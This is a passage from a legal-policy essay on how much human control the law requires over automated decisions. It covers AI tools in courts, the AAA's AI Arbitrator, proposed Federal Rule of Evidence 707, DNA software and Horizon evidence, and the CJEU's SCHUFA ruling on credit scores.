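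Pre-trial detention offers no comparable check. Detained people cannot prove that they would not have committed a crime, so when nobody can explain the prediction either, they have very little left to dispute. This approach keeps the difference between the two cases, but it is harder to apply than "the strictest level wins", and a court eager to clear its backlog will be tempted to find that errors are easy to catch. Someone other than the court that wants the software should probably make that assessment.

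### Laws that reserve judging to people

European lawmakers have mostly chosen uniform rules, which avoid the conflict because they don't depend on most of the properties. The least strict is the Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe its principle of user control, people who use AI in the justice system should be informed and in control of their choices, and nobody should treat the output as binding and final. This rules out level 3, but Amoroso and Tamburrini read the principle as allowing some autonomy below that level. They offer their own scheme to make the principle more precise.

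Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 61* (2024), AI tools can support judges but should not replace them, and final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides the interpretation of an EU law but creates no duties by itself. A program that issued binding orders at level 2 would still be hard to reconcile with this one, even for small sums. The recital distinguishes such work from purely ancillary tasks, such as removing names from judgments before publication.

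Italy has put the reservation into binding law. Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI to organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle ancillary administration. Until Italy has fully implemented the AI Act, the ministry must also authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts.

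The Italian reservation depends only on one what-property, the task. If the task is to decide, a magistrate must do it, whether the case concerns €400 or a life sentence and whether the program is a checklist or a neural network. Even checking that a claim meets the conditions for a payment order involves applying the law, so a magistrate must do that too. The European regulation on payment orders permits courts to automate this check but does not require it, so Italy can still have a human do it.

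The advantage is that no court has to argue about whether an error would be easy to reverse. The difficulty is instead in distinguishing deciding from helping. Valentina Maglione reported in *Technology and the future*, while the Italian law was still a bill, that courts and law firms were using AI for tasks ranging from organisation to analysing files and researching case law. A program that lists every document mentioning a certain payment helps the judge to assess the evidence, but if it lists only the documents it classifies as relevant, it has done part of the assessment.

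The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives guidance on which court software counts as high-risk under the AI Act. A program that only groups similar claims by their facts may count as preparatory rather than high-risk. If the same program also finds earlier rulings and suggests text for the new one, the Commission looks at the combined effect on the decision instead of judging each function separately. The Commission always treats a program that drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders as high-risk, however small the sum, because drafting is so close to the decision.

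Article 15 settles who must answer for a decision. Like Virginia's statute, it does not test whether that person has thought about the case.

### Arbitration by consent

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private person decide it, and courts can normally enforce the result. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for waivable rights fits naturally here. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened an "AI Arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The AAA now also offers it for commercial disputes of the same kind, according to its web page *AI Arbitrator*.

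Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500, and the other side has ten business days to accept. If it refuses and the contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes to the traditional process. If it accepts, both sides file their documents, the software summarises them, and each side can comment on the summaries. The software then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it, and normally has to finish within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

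This is close to court level 1, except that the arbitrator has no stated duty to justify changes. Amoroso and Tamburrini's guidance would support almost any level here. A commercial debt is a waivable right, so even level 3 might be acceptable with informed consent. But the software is generative AI, which favours level 0.

The AAA compensated for the uncertain technique by limiting the task and the setting. In *Practical Exposure to AI*, a presentation to the United Nations' trade law commission, Diana Didia (2026) lists a narrow initial scope among the design choices and gives predictability and auditability as the reasons. The Red Cross would similarly compensate for the limits of autonomous weapons by giving them an easier task, restricting their targets to tanks and other objects that are military by nature.

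The details make the human review look weaker. The software picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's list, although the parties can object and get another. The parties never see the draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it after a brief look. Once the award is out, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The parties also agree not to hold the arbitrator or the AAA liable and not to call either to testify. Some of these terms are common in ordinary arbitration, but here they make it very difficult for anyone outside the AAA to find out whether the human caught any of the software's errors. The AAA says that a human always decides, yet under its rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI Arbitrator.

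The AAA has estimated that the service could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. That would be a reduction of at least 40%. The AAA's own page reports smaller time savings in its early results, with cases resolved 20–25% faster, and cost savings of 35% or more in construction disputes. These results cover a short period, since the AI Arbitrator had not issued an award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

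This arrangement relies heavily on consent, which is fairly convincing when two building companies with lawyers choose a cheaper procedure. The AAA expects eventually to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, where consent would be less convincing. An employee might accept AI arbitration because the employer offers no affordable alternative. Under the present rules, a respondent can refuse AI arbitration after the dispute has begun, even if the contract requires AAA arbitration, and that protection would matter far more to an employee than to a builder. In the EU, the high-risk rules would apply to the software even if the parties consented, because recital 61 extends them to alternative dispute resolution that has legal effects for the parties.

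### Would software freeze the law?

D'Andrea (2026), in *Judiciary, Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, links the growing interest in predictive tools to the wish to reduce legal uncertainty as well as the backlog. Two suppliers with the same claim should not get different answers because they came before different judges. A program that applies one policy to both can prevent this, even in areas where judges have no time to read their colleagues' recent decisions.

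Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that the same uniformity would stop case law from developing. A program applies rules to new cases, whether programmers wrote those rules or the program extracted them from past decisions. A judge can also notice that society's moral views have changed and interpret the law differently. They call this ability "reflective" autonomy, and the program has only "performative" autonomy. If programs took over judging, the law would gradually stop reflecting the views of the people it governs. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the European Court of Human Rights, which held in a 2016 case against Romania that courts need a "dynamic and evolutive approach" to case law to avoid hindering reform or improvement.

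The Romanian judgment also supports the case for consistency. The court found a violation partly because Romania's highest court had decided similar cases in conflicting ways, which left people unable to know what the law was. Good judging involves both consistency and change, and the harm from losing either depends on the area of law.

The danger of freezing the law is serious in custody cases. A program trained on 40 years of judgments would learn from many in which judges assumed that young children belong with their mothers. If it reproduced that pattern in thousands of new cases, it would preserve an assumption that many judges have since abandoned. The conditions for an undisputed payment order, by contrast, hardly depend on changing moral views. They usually change because a legislator amends them, and a programmer can update the checklist the same day. The speed at which an area of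 law is developing would therefore be a sensible where-property, although Amoroso and Tamburrini do not list it.

Their technical premise has also weakened since 2021, because a current language model can write a reasoned argument for overruling a precedent, including one based on changed social attitudes. The remaining objection is about authority. A judge who changes the law has been appointed to interpret it, gives reasons under their own name and can be overruled by a higher court. If a model began to decide custody cases differently after an update, it would change the law without any of this, and possibly without anyone noticing.

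Human appeal courts could keep developing the law while software handled the simplest cases below them, and developers could retrain the software on the new appeal rulings. But if most parties accept a quick and cheap answer from a program, fewer disputes will reach the judges who could reconsider the rule. Retraining also helps less if most recent decisions are drafts that the program wrote and judges approved unchanged, because the program would learn from its own earlier output. The AAA's tool avoids part of this problem, since arbitration awards do not bind later courts. But Quinn Emanuel describes the tool as applying historical decision-making to new facts, and a contractor with an unprecedented kind of delay might reasonably prefer a person who starts from the contract.

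### The duty to justify a departure

A judge who wants to develop the law will often have to disagree with a program trained on past cases. At court level 1, judges must justify disagreeing with the program but not following it. Amoroso and Tamburrini include this duty in their definition of the level without arguing for it.

Requiring judges to give written reasons for departing from the program's result does have some merits. It can stop them from departing on a whim or out of prejudice. An appeal court can examine the reasons, and the developer can learn from them where the program fails. If a judge refuses a payment order that meets every condition on the checklist, the supplier deserves to know why.

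The duty makes it easier for a judge to agree with the program than to disagree. Suppose a judge has 30 detention hearings in a day and the program recommends detention in 12 of them. Following a recommendation takes a signature, while rejecting it takes a written paragraph. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the file will show that the judge overrode a warning, whereas nobody will find out if a detained person would have done no harm. The duty thus adds to automation bias and to the judge's interest in avoiding blame. Studies of risk scores in real courts are needed to establish how far judges yield to such pressure, but the incentive clearly favors agreement. An opaque program makes disagreeing even harder, because the judge has to answer a recommendation that came without reasons.

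The duty therefore suits routine tasks with conditions that anyone can check, but is a poor fit for detention or custody. The guidance nevertheless permits level 1 for those decisions too. Under Italy's law, the duty might not be lawful in those decisions, because requiring a magistrate to give special reasons for departing from a program's proposal gives that proposal some legal weight, and Article 15 reserves the decision entirely to the magistrate.

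A fairer duty would require reasons for the decision itself, whether or not the judge agrees with the program. Many legal systems already require judges to explain their decisions, so the main change would be to stop them from citing the program's recommendation as a sufficient reason. In detention hearings, the judge could also record a provisional view before seeing the recommendation. This would add a few minutes to each hearing but let a reviewer see how often the program changed the judge's mind. In arbitration, where the parties now see only the final award, the AAA could also release the software's draft so that the losing side could compare the two.

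## Machine output as evidence

Before a court decides a case, someone has to rule on which evidence is admissible. Amoroso and Tamburrini give this as an example of routine work that a program might do at court level 1 or 2. But some evidence is itself a program's output, such as an estimate of whose DNA is on a gun, or a record showing that a shop's till is thousands of pounds short. To rule on whether such evidence is admissible, a person or a program has to judge whether that output is correct.

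Evidence law divides human control over machine output among three people. A judge decides whether the jury may hear it. An expert witness explains how the result was produced and vouches for it under oath. The opposing party can question that expert and call another who disagrees. The three depend on each other, because the judge learns about a method mostly from the experts, and the jury learns its weaknesses from the opposing party's questions.

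### Output without a witness

Suppose a forensic examiner testifies that the face in some security footage is the defendant's. The defence lawyer can ask which features she compared, how often she has been wrong and whether she knew whom the police suspected. If a police officer instead runs the footage through facial recognition software and reads out the result, he can confirm little more than that he ran the software. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) uses a similar example to show a gap in American law. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts evidence rules for US federal courts.

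The gap exists because the usual safeguards apply to people. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. The hearsay rule generally excludes statements by people who are not in court, because the opponent cannot cross-examine them. The committee thinks this rule probably doesn't cover AI output, since a program could not be cross-examined even in court. American defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert may not present an absent analyst's report on a drug test to the jury. A prosecutor can respond by calling the analyst to testify, which is not possible with a program.

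The remaining rules mainly concern authenticity, meaning whether an item is what the party says it is. A written certificate can be enough to authenticate computer output, and the standard of proof is low. According to the abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a victim or a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

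An opponent can still challenge the output with studies, data and their own expert, or show that the program has contradicted itself. They can also test software more thoroughly than a human witness. A defence expert could run a program a thousand times with slightly different inputs to see when the answer changes, but no human examiner would agree to be tested that way. The defence can only do this if it has access to the program and the data.

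### What Rule 707 would require

In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. In the text that Furman (2025), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out, the rule applies if a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and the same evidence would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The judge may then admit it only if it meets the requirements of Rule 702. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, the output:

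- will help the jury, or the judge in a trial without one;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

A final sentence exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments".

This is a bridge rule. Its main condition is a what-property, that the machine does work for which a court would otherwise need an expert. The exemption adds a how-property, simplicity. The required control is a finding by a judge. The judge is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense because the jury does not hear the machine's output until the judge has ruled.

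Under the committee's draft explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether someone can reproduce the output. They should also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system, and whether the opposing party has had enough information about how it works.

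The note also says that when nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by showing how the developer trained the system and by proving, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. Human experts who rely on experience similarly have to explain why that experience supports their conclusion. The note is more precise than Amoroso and Tamburrini's guidance on deep learning because it specifies that good test results can outweigh the opacity.

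### A thermometer, a DNA program and an enhanced video

If an investigator measures a body's temperature with a thermometer, the published rule would not apply to the reading, because a thermometer is a simple scientific instrument and probably also because reading one aloud takes no expertise. If the prosecution then offers an app's estimate of the time of death based on that reading, the thermometer's exemption does not cover the estimate. The rule applies to the app's output and requires a reliability finding, however simple the formula, because estimating the time of death is a task a pathologist would normally perform as an expert.

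DNA-mixture programs are far more complex. Suppose that three people have touched a gun and a swab from its grip contains DNA from all of them, in unequal and partly degraded amounts. An analyst looking at the data may be unable to separate the three profiles. The program models many possible combinations and calculates a likelihood ratio:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unknown person contributed instead*

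A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. A jury that sees only a printout could easily mistake this for million-to-one odds that the suspect touched the gun, but those odds also depend on the other evidence.

If an analyst presents the ratio, as is usual in criminal trials, Rule 702 already applies. If the prosecution offers only the printout with a certificate, the judge would apply the same four tests under Rule 707. The last test could matter most, because in 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found that the available studies supported such programs for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. A result from a mixture of five people could therefore fail that test even if the program worked well on simpler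 samples.

Suppose security footage shows a blurred object in someone's hand, and a learned video-enhancement tool turns it into a sharp image of a pistol. Developers train such tools on pairs of blurred and clear images to fill in the most likely detail. If the footage recorded only a dozen pixels of the object, the barrel and trigger come largely from the training data. The party offering the video may argue that it is just a clearer copy and contains no opinion, but a judge should treat those details as an inference about what the camera would have shown, much like an artist's drawing. The tool would probably fail a reliability test unless somebody had measured how often it turns phones into pistols at this resolution. Merely brightening the whole frame would not raise this problem.

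In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a triple-murder case, a Washington State judge excluded a defence video that had been enhanced with a tool of this kind. The defence called a witness who had worked on the video, but his testimony was not enough because he could not show that forensic video analysts accepted the method.

### Too broad, too vague, or an invitation

Of the 59 written comments on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 that arrived by the deadline of 16 February 2026, only three supported the published text without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it, as Furman reports. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standards, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

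The most common complaint was that "machine-generated", read literally, covers faxes, emails and the contents of a phone. The condition that the output would otherwise need an expert already excludes most of these, but a party would have to argue this each time. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 therefore covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines, in the words of a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

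The new term may exclude too much. A DNA program calculates how well two hypotheses fit some data, which may not count as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The draft note refers more broadly to drawing inferences, which would cover the program, but a prosecutor could rely on the narrower text of the rule. In late 2025 the committee had rejected a similar change, to "machine learning", partly because it wanted to cover sophisticated computer systems of every kind. "Computer-generated conclusions", which the law professor Andrea Roth has suggested, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, might be better. It would include the DNA ratio and the time of death but leave out emails, and no court would have to define AI.

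Commentators also found the exemption for "simple scientific instruments" too vague. A breath-alcohol device is small and familiar but contains software that few drivers could check. The committee considered exempting machines whose reliability the general public knows, but decided that public opinion was too ill-defined a standard. The revised draft replaces the original exemption with one for facts beyond reasonable dispute, of which a judge may take judicial notice. Courts already take judicial notice of distances from Google Maps. The Department of Justice objected that judicial notice is subjective. Roth expected some uncertainty at first, until courts agreed on which technologies qualify. Her answer is plausible for maps, which anyone can compare with a road sign, but new forensic tools will keep arriving before courts have agreed on the old ones.

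A third objection was that the rule would invite parties to replace expert witnesses with software, submitting a printout and a validation study instead. Law360 quotes Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this", and without any reliability test. The committee changed the draft so that a party ordinarily has to provide an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. Other proof would be enough only in exceptional circumstances.

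This answers the objection only in part. The expert has to satisfy the judge before the trial, and Roth assumes that an affidavit could sometimes be enough even for that. The party may then present the output to the jury with no expert present, so the opponent has nobody to question in front of the jury. The draft note acknowledges this concern and suggests warning jurors that machine evidence can be wrong. An earlier wording would have told them not to assume that machine evidence was reliable "or unreliable" just because a machine produced it. The revision dropped "or unreliable", which makes sense if jurors are more likely to trust a machine too much than too little.

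The committee also considered a version that required an expert at trial. It would have made Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702, and members preferred the looser version. The looser version seems reasonable for a civil dispute over a machine's maintenance log. In a murder trial, letting the defence question an expert is worth the extra day of the expert's time. None of the drafts distinguishes between the two settings, so the rule does not depend on where the machine's output is used.

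Some critics wanted separate standards for machines. A submission in the January 2026 hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that judges should not have to adapt "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to models and algorithms. The committee replied that an expert who relied on a program would then have to meet two standards, one for the testimony and one for the program.

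### A rule on hold

The Department of Justice opposes Rule 707. It told the committee in May 2026 that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts and that judges could already require an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence, and gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but if an AI tool then searches the messages to infer who works with whom, it does work that an analyst would otherwise do. If the Department is right that such evidence is still rare, the rule would seldom apply and so would do little harm for now. The rule's main drawback is that its current wording would cause many disputes over what counts as AI.

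On 7 May the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for another round of comments until it had consulted technical experts and lawyers. The proposals its parent body released after meeting in June include evidence rules 104 and 902 but not 707, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

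The committee scheduled the conference for 15 October 2026, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). It was to consider whether the rule was necessary, along with a separate draft on deepfakes, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The rule's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Bellin, who seeks a solution in the hearsay rule, writes that the states have not reached a consensus either.

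### The source code in *State v. Pickett*

A judge needs enough information to rule on reliability, and the developer may not want to provide it. In April 2017, two gunmen shot at a group of people in Jersey City, New Jersey, killing a man and wounding a girl. Police recovered a handgun and a ski mask, and prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder. The samples from these items contained DNA from several people. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to the items.

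New Jersey requires the judge to hold a hearing on whether a new scientific method is reliable enough for the jury. Pickett's lawyers wanted their own experts to read TrueAllele's source code before that hearing. Cybergenetics regarded the code as a trade secret and offered an inspection under strict conditions, including a million-dollar liability if the code leaked. Its founder also argued that reading the code was pointless. A reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish the roughly 170,000 lines. The company believed validation studies already showed that the program worked. The trial judge refused to order access on the defence's terms.

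In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court reversed that decision and ordered the prosecution to provide the code and related documents under a protective order, which would let the experts work while limiting what they could reveal. People connected with Cybergenetics had taken part in many of the validation studies. The court also pointed to coding faults found in two other DNA programs, STRmix and New York City's FST, after laboratories had begun using them in criminal cases. For future requests, judges should consider how well the defence has explained its need for the code, how specific the request is, and whether a protective order can keep the code secret.

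The court decided what the defence needed to dispute TrueAllele's reliability, without deciding whether the program was reliable. That decision seems right, even though the company had a point about testing. A validation study measures how often a program is wrong across many samples. It can easily miss a fault that appears only in rare cases, such as very small samples from close relatives, and the defendant's sample may be one of those cases. Reading the code might reveal such a fault, though with 170,000 lines it might not. The defence therefore benefits most from having both the code and a working copy of the program, so its experts can look for anything suspicious and then test it.

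### The English presumption and the Post Office

English courts start from the opposite position and presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The rule grew out of cases about mechanical devices such as speedometers and traffic lights. But section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. The presumption then applied to all computers, however complex.

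In the same year, the Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the local sub-postmaster responsible. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data, most of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting because they could not explain the shortfall and feared a theft charge.

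Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, pleaded not guilty to stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data and error records, and they asked the court to stop the case because they had not received enough. The court refused, and in 2010 a jury convicted her. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. A Fujitsu engineer had testified for the prosecution. Misra had her own expert, but this gave her little protection because the expert could not examine what Fujitsu knew.

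In a 2019 civil case, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. The Post Office also withheld information that it had a duty to disclose, whatever the rule on computer evidence. But the presumption made that failure far more damaging, because a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault to rebut it, and that evidence was in the Post Office's and Fujitsu's files. If the old section 69 had still applied, the prosecution would first have had to produce evidence that the computer was working properly, although a short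 certificate from an engineer might have been enough.

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested that the change should not cover material that a device merely records, such as text messages. This is close to the distinction between a copy of a phone and an analysis of its contents, and borderline cases are hard to classify under either. For example, Horizon could be described as merely recording stamp sales, but it calculated the shortfall from many transactions.

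### Access to the data in *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*

The European Court of Human Rights has treated access to electronic evidence as part of the right to a fair trial. A Turkish court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to more than six years in prison for membership of the movement that Türkiye blames for the coup attempt of July 2016. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Türkiye's intelligence agency had obtained the app's server data and produced lists of users from it. Yalçınkaya denied using ByLock and asked for the raw data and an independent examination.

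His request was reasonable, because the lists had contained errors. In December 2017 Turkish prosecutors announced that other apps had redirected more than 11,000 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their owners' knowledge. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the court's Grand Chamber found a violation of the right to a fair trial. It did not object to electronic evidence as such, and it accepted that a state may sometimes have good reasons to withhold raw data. But the Turkish courts had given no reason for withholding the data and had not responded properly to his request for an independent check. Letting him read the authorities' reports on the data did not make up for this. The court also found that the Turkish courts had violated the principle of no punishment without law by treating use of the app as almost automatic proof of the crime.

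The judgment goes further than *Pickett* in one respect, because it concerns the data as well as the program. Even a perfect program would have listed someone whose phone another app had secretly redirected. An expert would need the connection records to discover the redirection, because the code would not show it.

### Is admissibility a routine task?

Light human control suits some rulings on admissibility. A program could check whether a party gave notice of its evidence on time or attached the required certificate, and a judge could review the result if someone objected. Light control is much less suited to ruling on whether a DNA program is reliable enough for a jury. The New Jersey courts took years just to settle what the defence could see, and in a case with little other evidence, a ruling on reliability may decide the verdict.

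Court level 2, at which a human checks a program's decision only on request, would be especially risky for such rulings. Unlike the customer with the €400 invoice, a defendant often cannot identify the mistake, so a right to object is of little use. Misra knew that she had not taken the money, but she could not show what had gone wrong inside Horizon.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's guidance reserves decisions on personal freedom for levels 0 and 1, which would partly correct their example. If a ruling on evidence can lead to someone's imprisonment, the fact that the case is criminal should count for more than the ruling's classification as procedural. Even at level 1, the duty to justify departures from the program's recommendation would favour admitting the evidence whenever the program recommended it. The burden should stay on the party that offers the output, as it would under Rule 707.

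## Credit scores: when a calculation counts as a decision

A judge must admit a DNA result before the jury hears it, and the jury must still reach a verdict. A credit score, however, may settle a loan application before anyone at the bank has read the file. How Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, applies depends largely on whether the score only informs the decision or in effect determines it.

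### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A decision to cancel someone's housing benefit has a legal effect because it removes an entitlement. Nobody is entitled to a bank loan, but being refused one can matter just as much. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

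There are three exceptions. A *controller*, meaning the organisation that determines why and how it uses personal data, may rely on a fully automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

In all three cases the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

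As a bridge rule, Article 22 requires a human to take part in significant decisions unless an exception applies. Under an exception, the program's decision stands and a human looks at it only on request, which resembles court level 2. Like Virginia's statute, the rule contains no how-property.

A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee signs whatever the software proposes, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The AI Act adds a separate duty to oversee the system itself.

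### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. SCHUFA groups people with similar characteristics and estimates each person's probability of repayment by assuming they will behave as their group has. It sells these estimates to banks and other businesses.

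A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection regulator in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

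SCHUFA's argument has some merit. A credit agency calculates a score without knowing how much risk a bank wants to take, and the bank decides whether to lend. But if the bank rejects everyone whose score falls below a fixed threshold, a rejected applicant learns little by asking the bank for reasons. The applicant would learn more by asking how the agency calculated the score.

The Court reached a similar result by going through the conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, partly because recital 71 says that a decision may include a "measure". Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the business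 that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

The Court looked for human involvement in the calculation of the score, where there was none, rather than in the handling of the loan. If a bank employee has to sign each refusal, no loan is refused without human approval, but whether the score is itself a decision is a separate legal question, as Baum and Laux note. After SCHUFA, a credit agency cannot defend itself simply by pointing to the employee at the bank.

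The Court's main practical reason was that SCHUFA's reading would have left a gap. If only the bank's step counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain its logic, because the duty to explain applies to whoever makes the automated decision. The bank would have to explain the score but generally could not, since it does not know how the agency calculates it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The argument is strong, although a legislator could also have closed the gap by requiring agencies to explain every score, whether or not it counted as a decision.

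Treating the score as a decision adds a duty to explain and, more importantly, means that SCHUFA needs an exception to Article 22. The CJEU held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains. The Wiesbaden court thought that only section 31 of the German data protection act could provide an exception, but seriously doubted that it did, because the section regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. It is also unclear whether an agency can rely on the contract exception when the applicant's contract would be with the bank.

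Law firm partner Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the agency "rather than just on the lender". The right to human intervention therefore applies at SCHUFA, where someone can correct a false entry about an unpaid bill but cannot grant the loan. An applicant who wants a person to consider an unusual income or a recent divorce still needs someone at the bank.

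Whether the rule applies depends on how much the output actually influences the result. This property does not fit neatly into Amoroso and Tamburrini's three kinds, because the influence can change while the program and its setting stay the same. It is closest to a what-property, if the task is defined by what the output does in practice rather than by what the supplier calls it. The SCHUFA test could also help distinguish deciding from helping under Italy's law on judges, since it would treat help that settles almost every case as a decision.

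### Three lenders with the same score

Suppose three lenders buy the same score from the same agency. Each receives 10,000 loan applications a year, and the agency rates 1,000 of the applicants as poor risks. All the figures in this example are invented.

The first lender always follows the score, so it refuses all 1,000. The score is clearly a decision here, and it would still be one even if an employee had to press a button to send each refusal.

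The second lender overrides the score in 2% of cases, which is 200 applications. If the overrides are spread evenly, only 20 of the 1,000 people with poor scores get a loan. The lender refuses the other 98%, which is very close to "almost all cases", so a court would probably treat the score as a decision. But if all 200 overrides are loans to people with poor scores, the lender refuses 80% of them, and it is much less certain that a court would treat the score as a decision. Lenders who want to look independent will choose whichever percentage sounds better, so a regulator should ask for the refusal rate among people with poor scores.

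Even that rate does not measure influence directly. Loan officers who study the payslips and debts before they open the score may agree with it 98% of the time because the score is good. Officers who never read the payslips would produce the same figure. The lender could tell the two apart by giving its officers copies of the same files, half with a poor score attached and half with a good one:

*influence = share refused with a poor score − share refused with a good score*

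If the officers refuse 50% of files when the score is poor and 45% of the same files when it is good, the score's influence is five percentage points, and the officers are mostly deciding for themselves. If they refuse 98% and 2%, its influence is 96 points, and the score effectively determines the decision. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers depart from a score, but the example shows why an override rate alone cannot settle the legal question.

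The third lender weighs the score alongside income, existing debts and time in the present job. It refuses 600 of the 1,000 poor risks, and in the test with copied files the influence is 25 points. On these facts, the score probably does not count as a decision. However, the CJEU said only that "almost all cases" was enough, and did not say whether a smaller share would be.

The law is also unsettled on whether to measure a score's influence across a lender's practice or in the individual case. The Court relied on what banks generally do, but Article 22 protects individuals. For an applicant at the third lender whose income and debts are borderline, the score may determine the outcome, even though it rarely does for other applicants. Similarly, if a lender automatically refuses everyone below a cut-off and reviews the remaining files carefully, the score determines the outcome for people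 below the cut-off, whatever its average influence across all applicants.

The same reasoning extends beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a parallel with AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. If software ranks 300 job applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 files, the manager chooses who gets the job, but the other 280 applicants are rejected on their ranking alone.

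### What the company must explain

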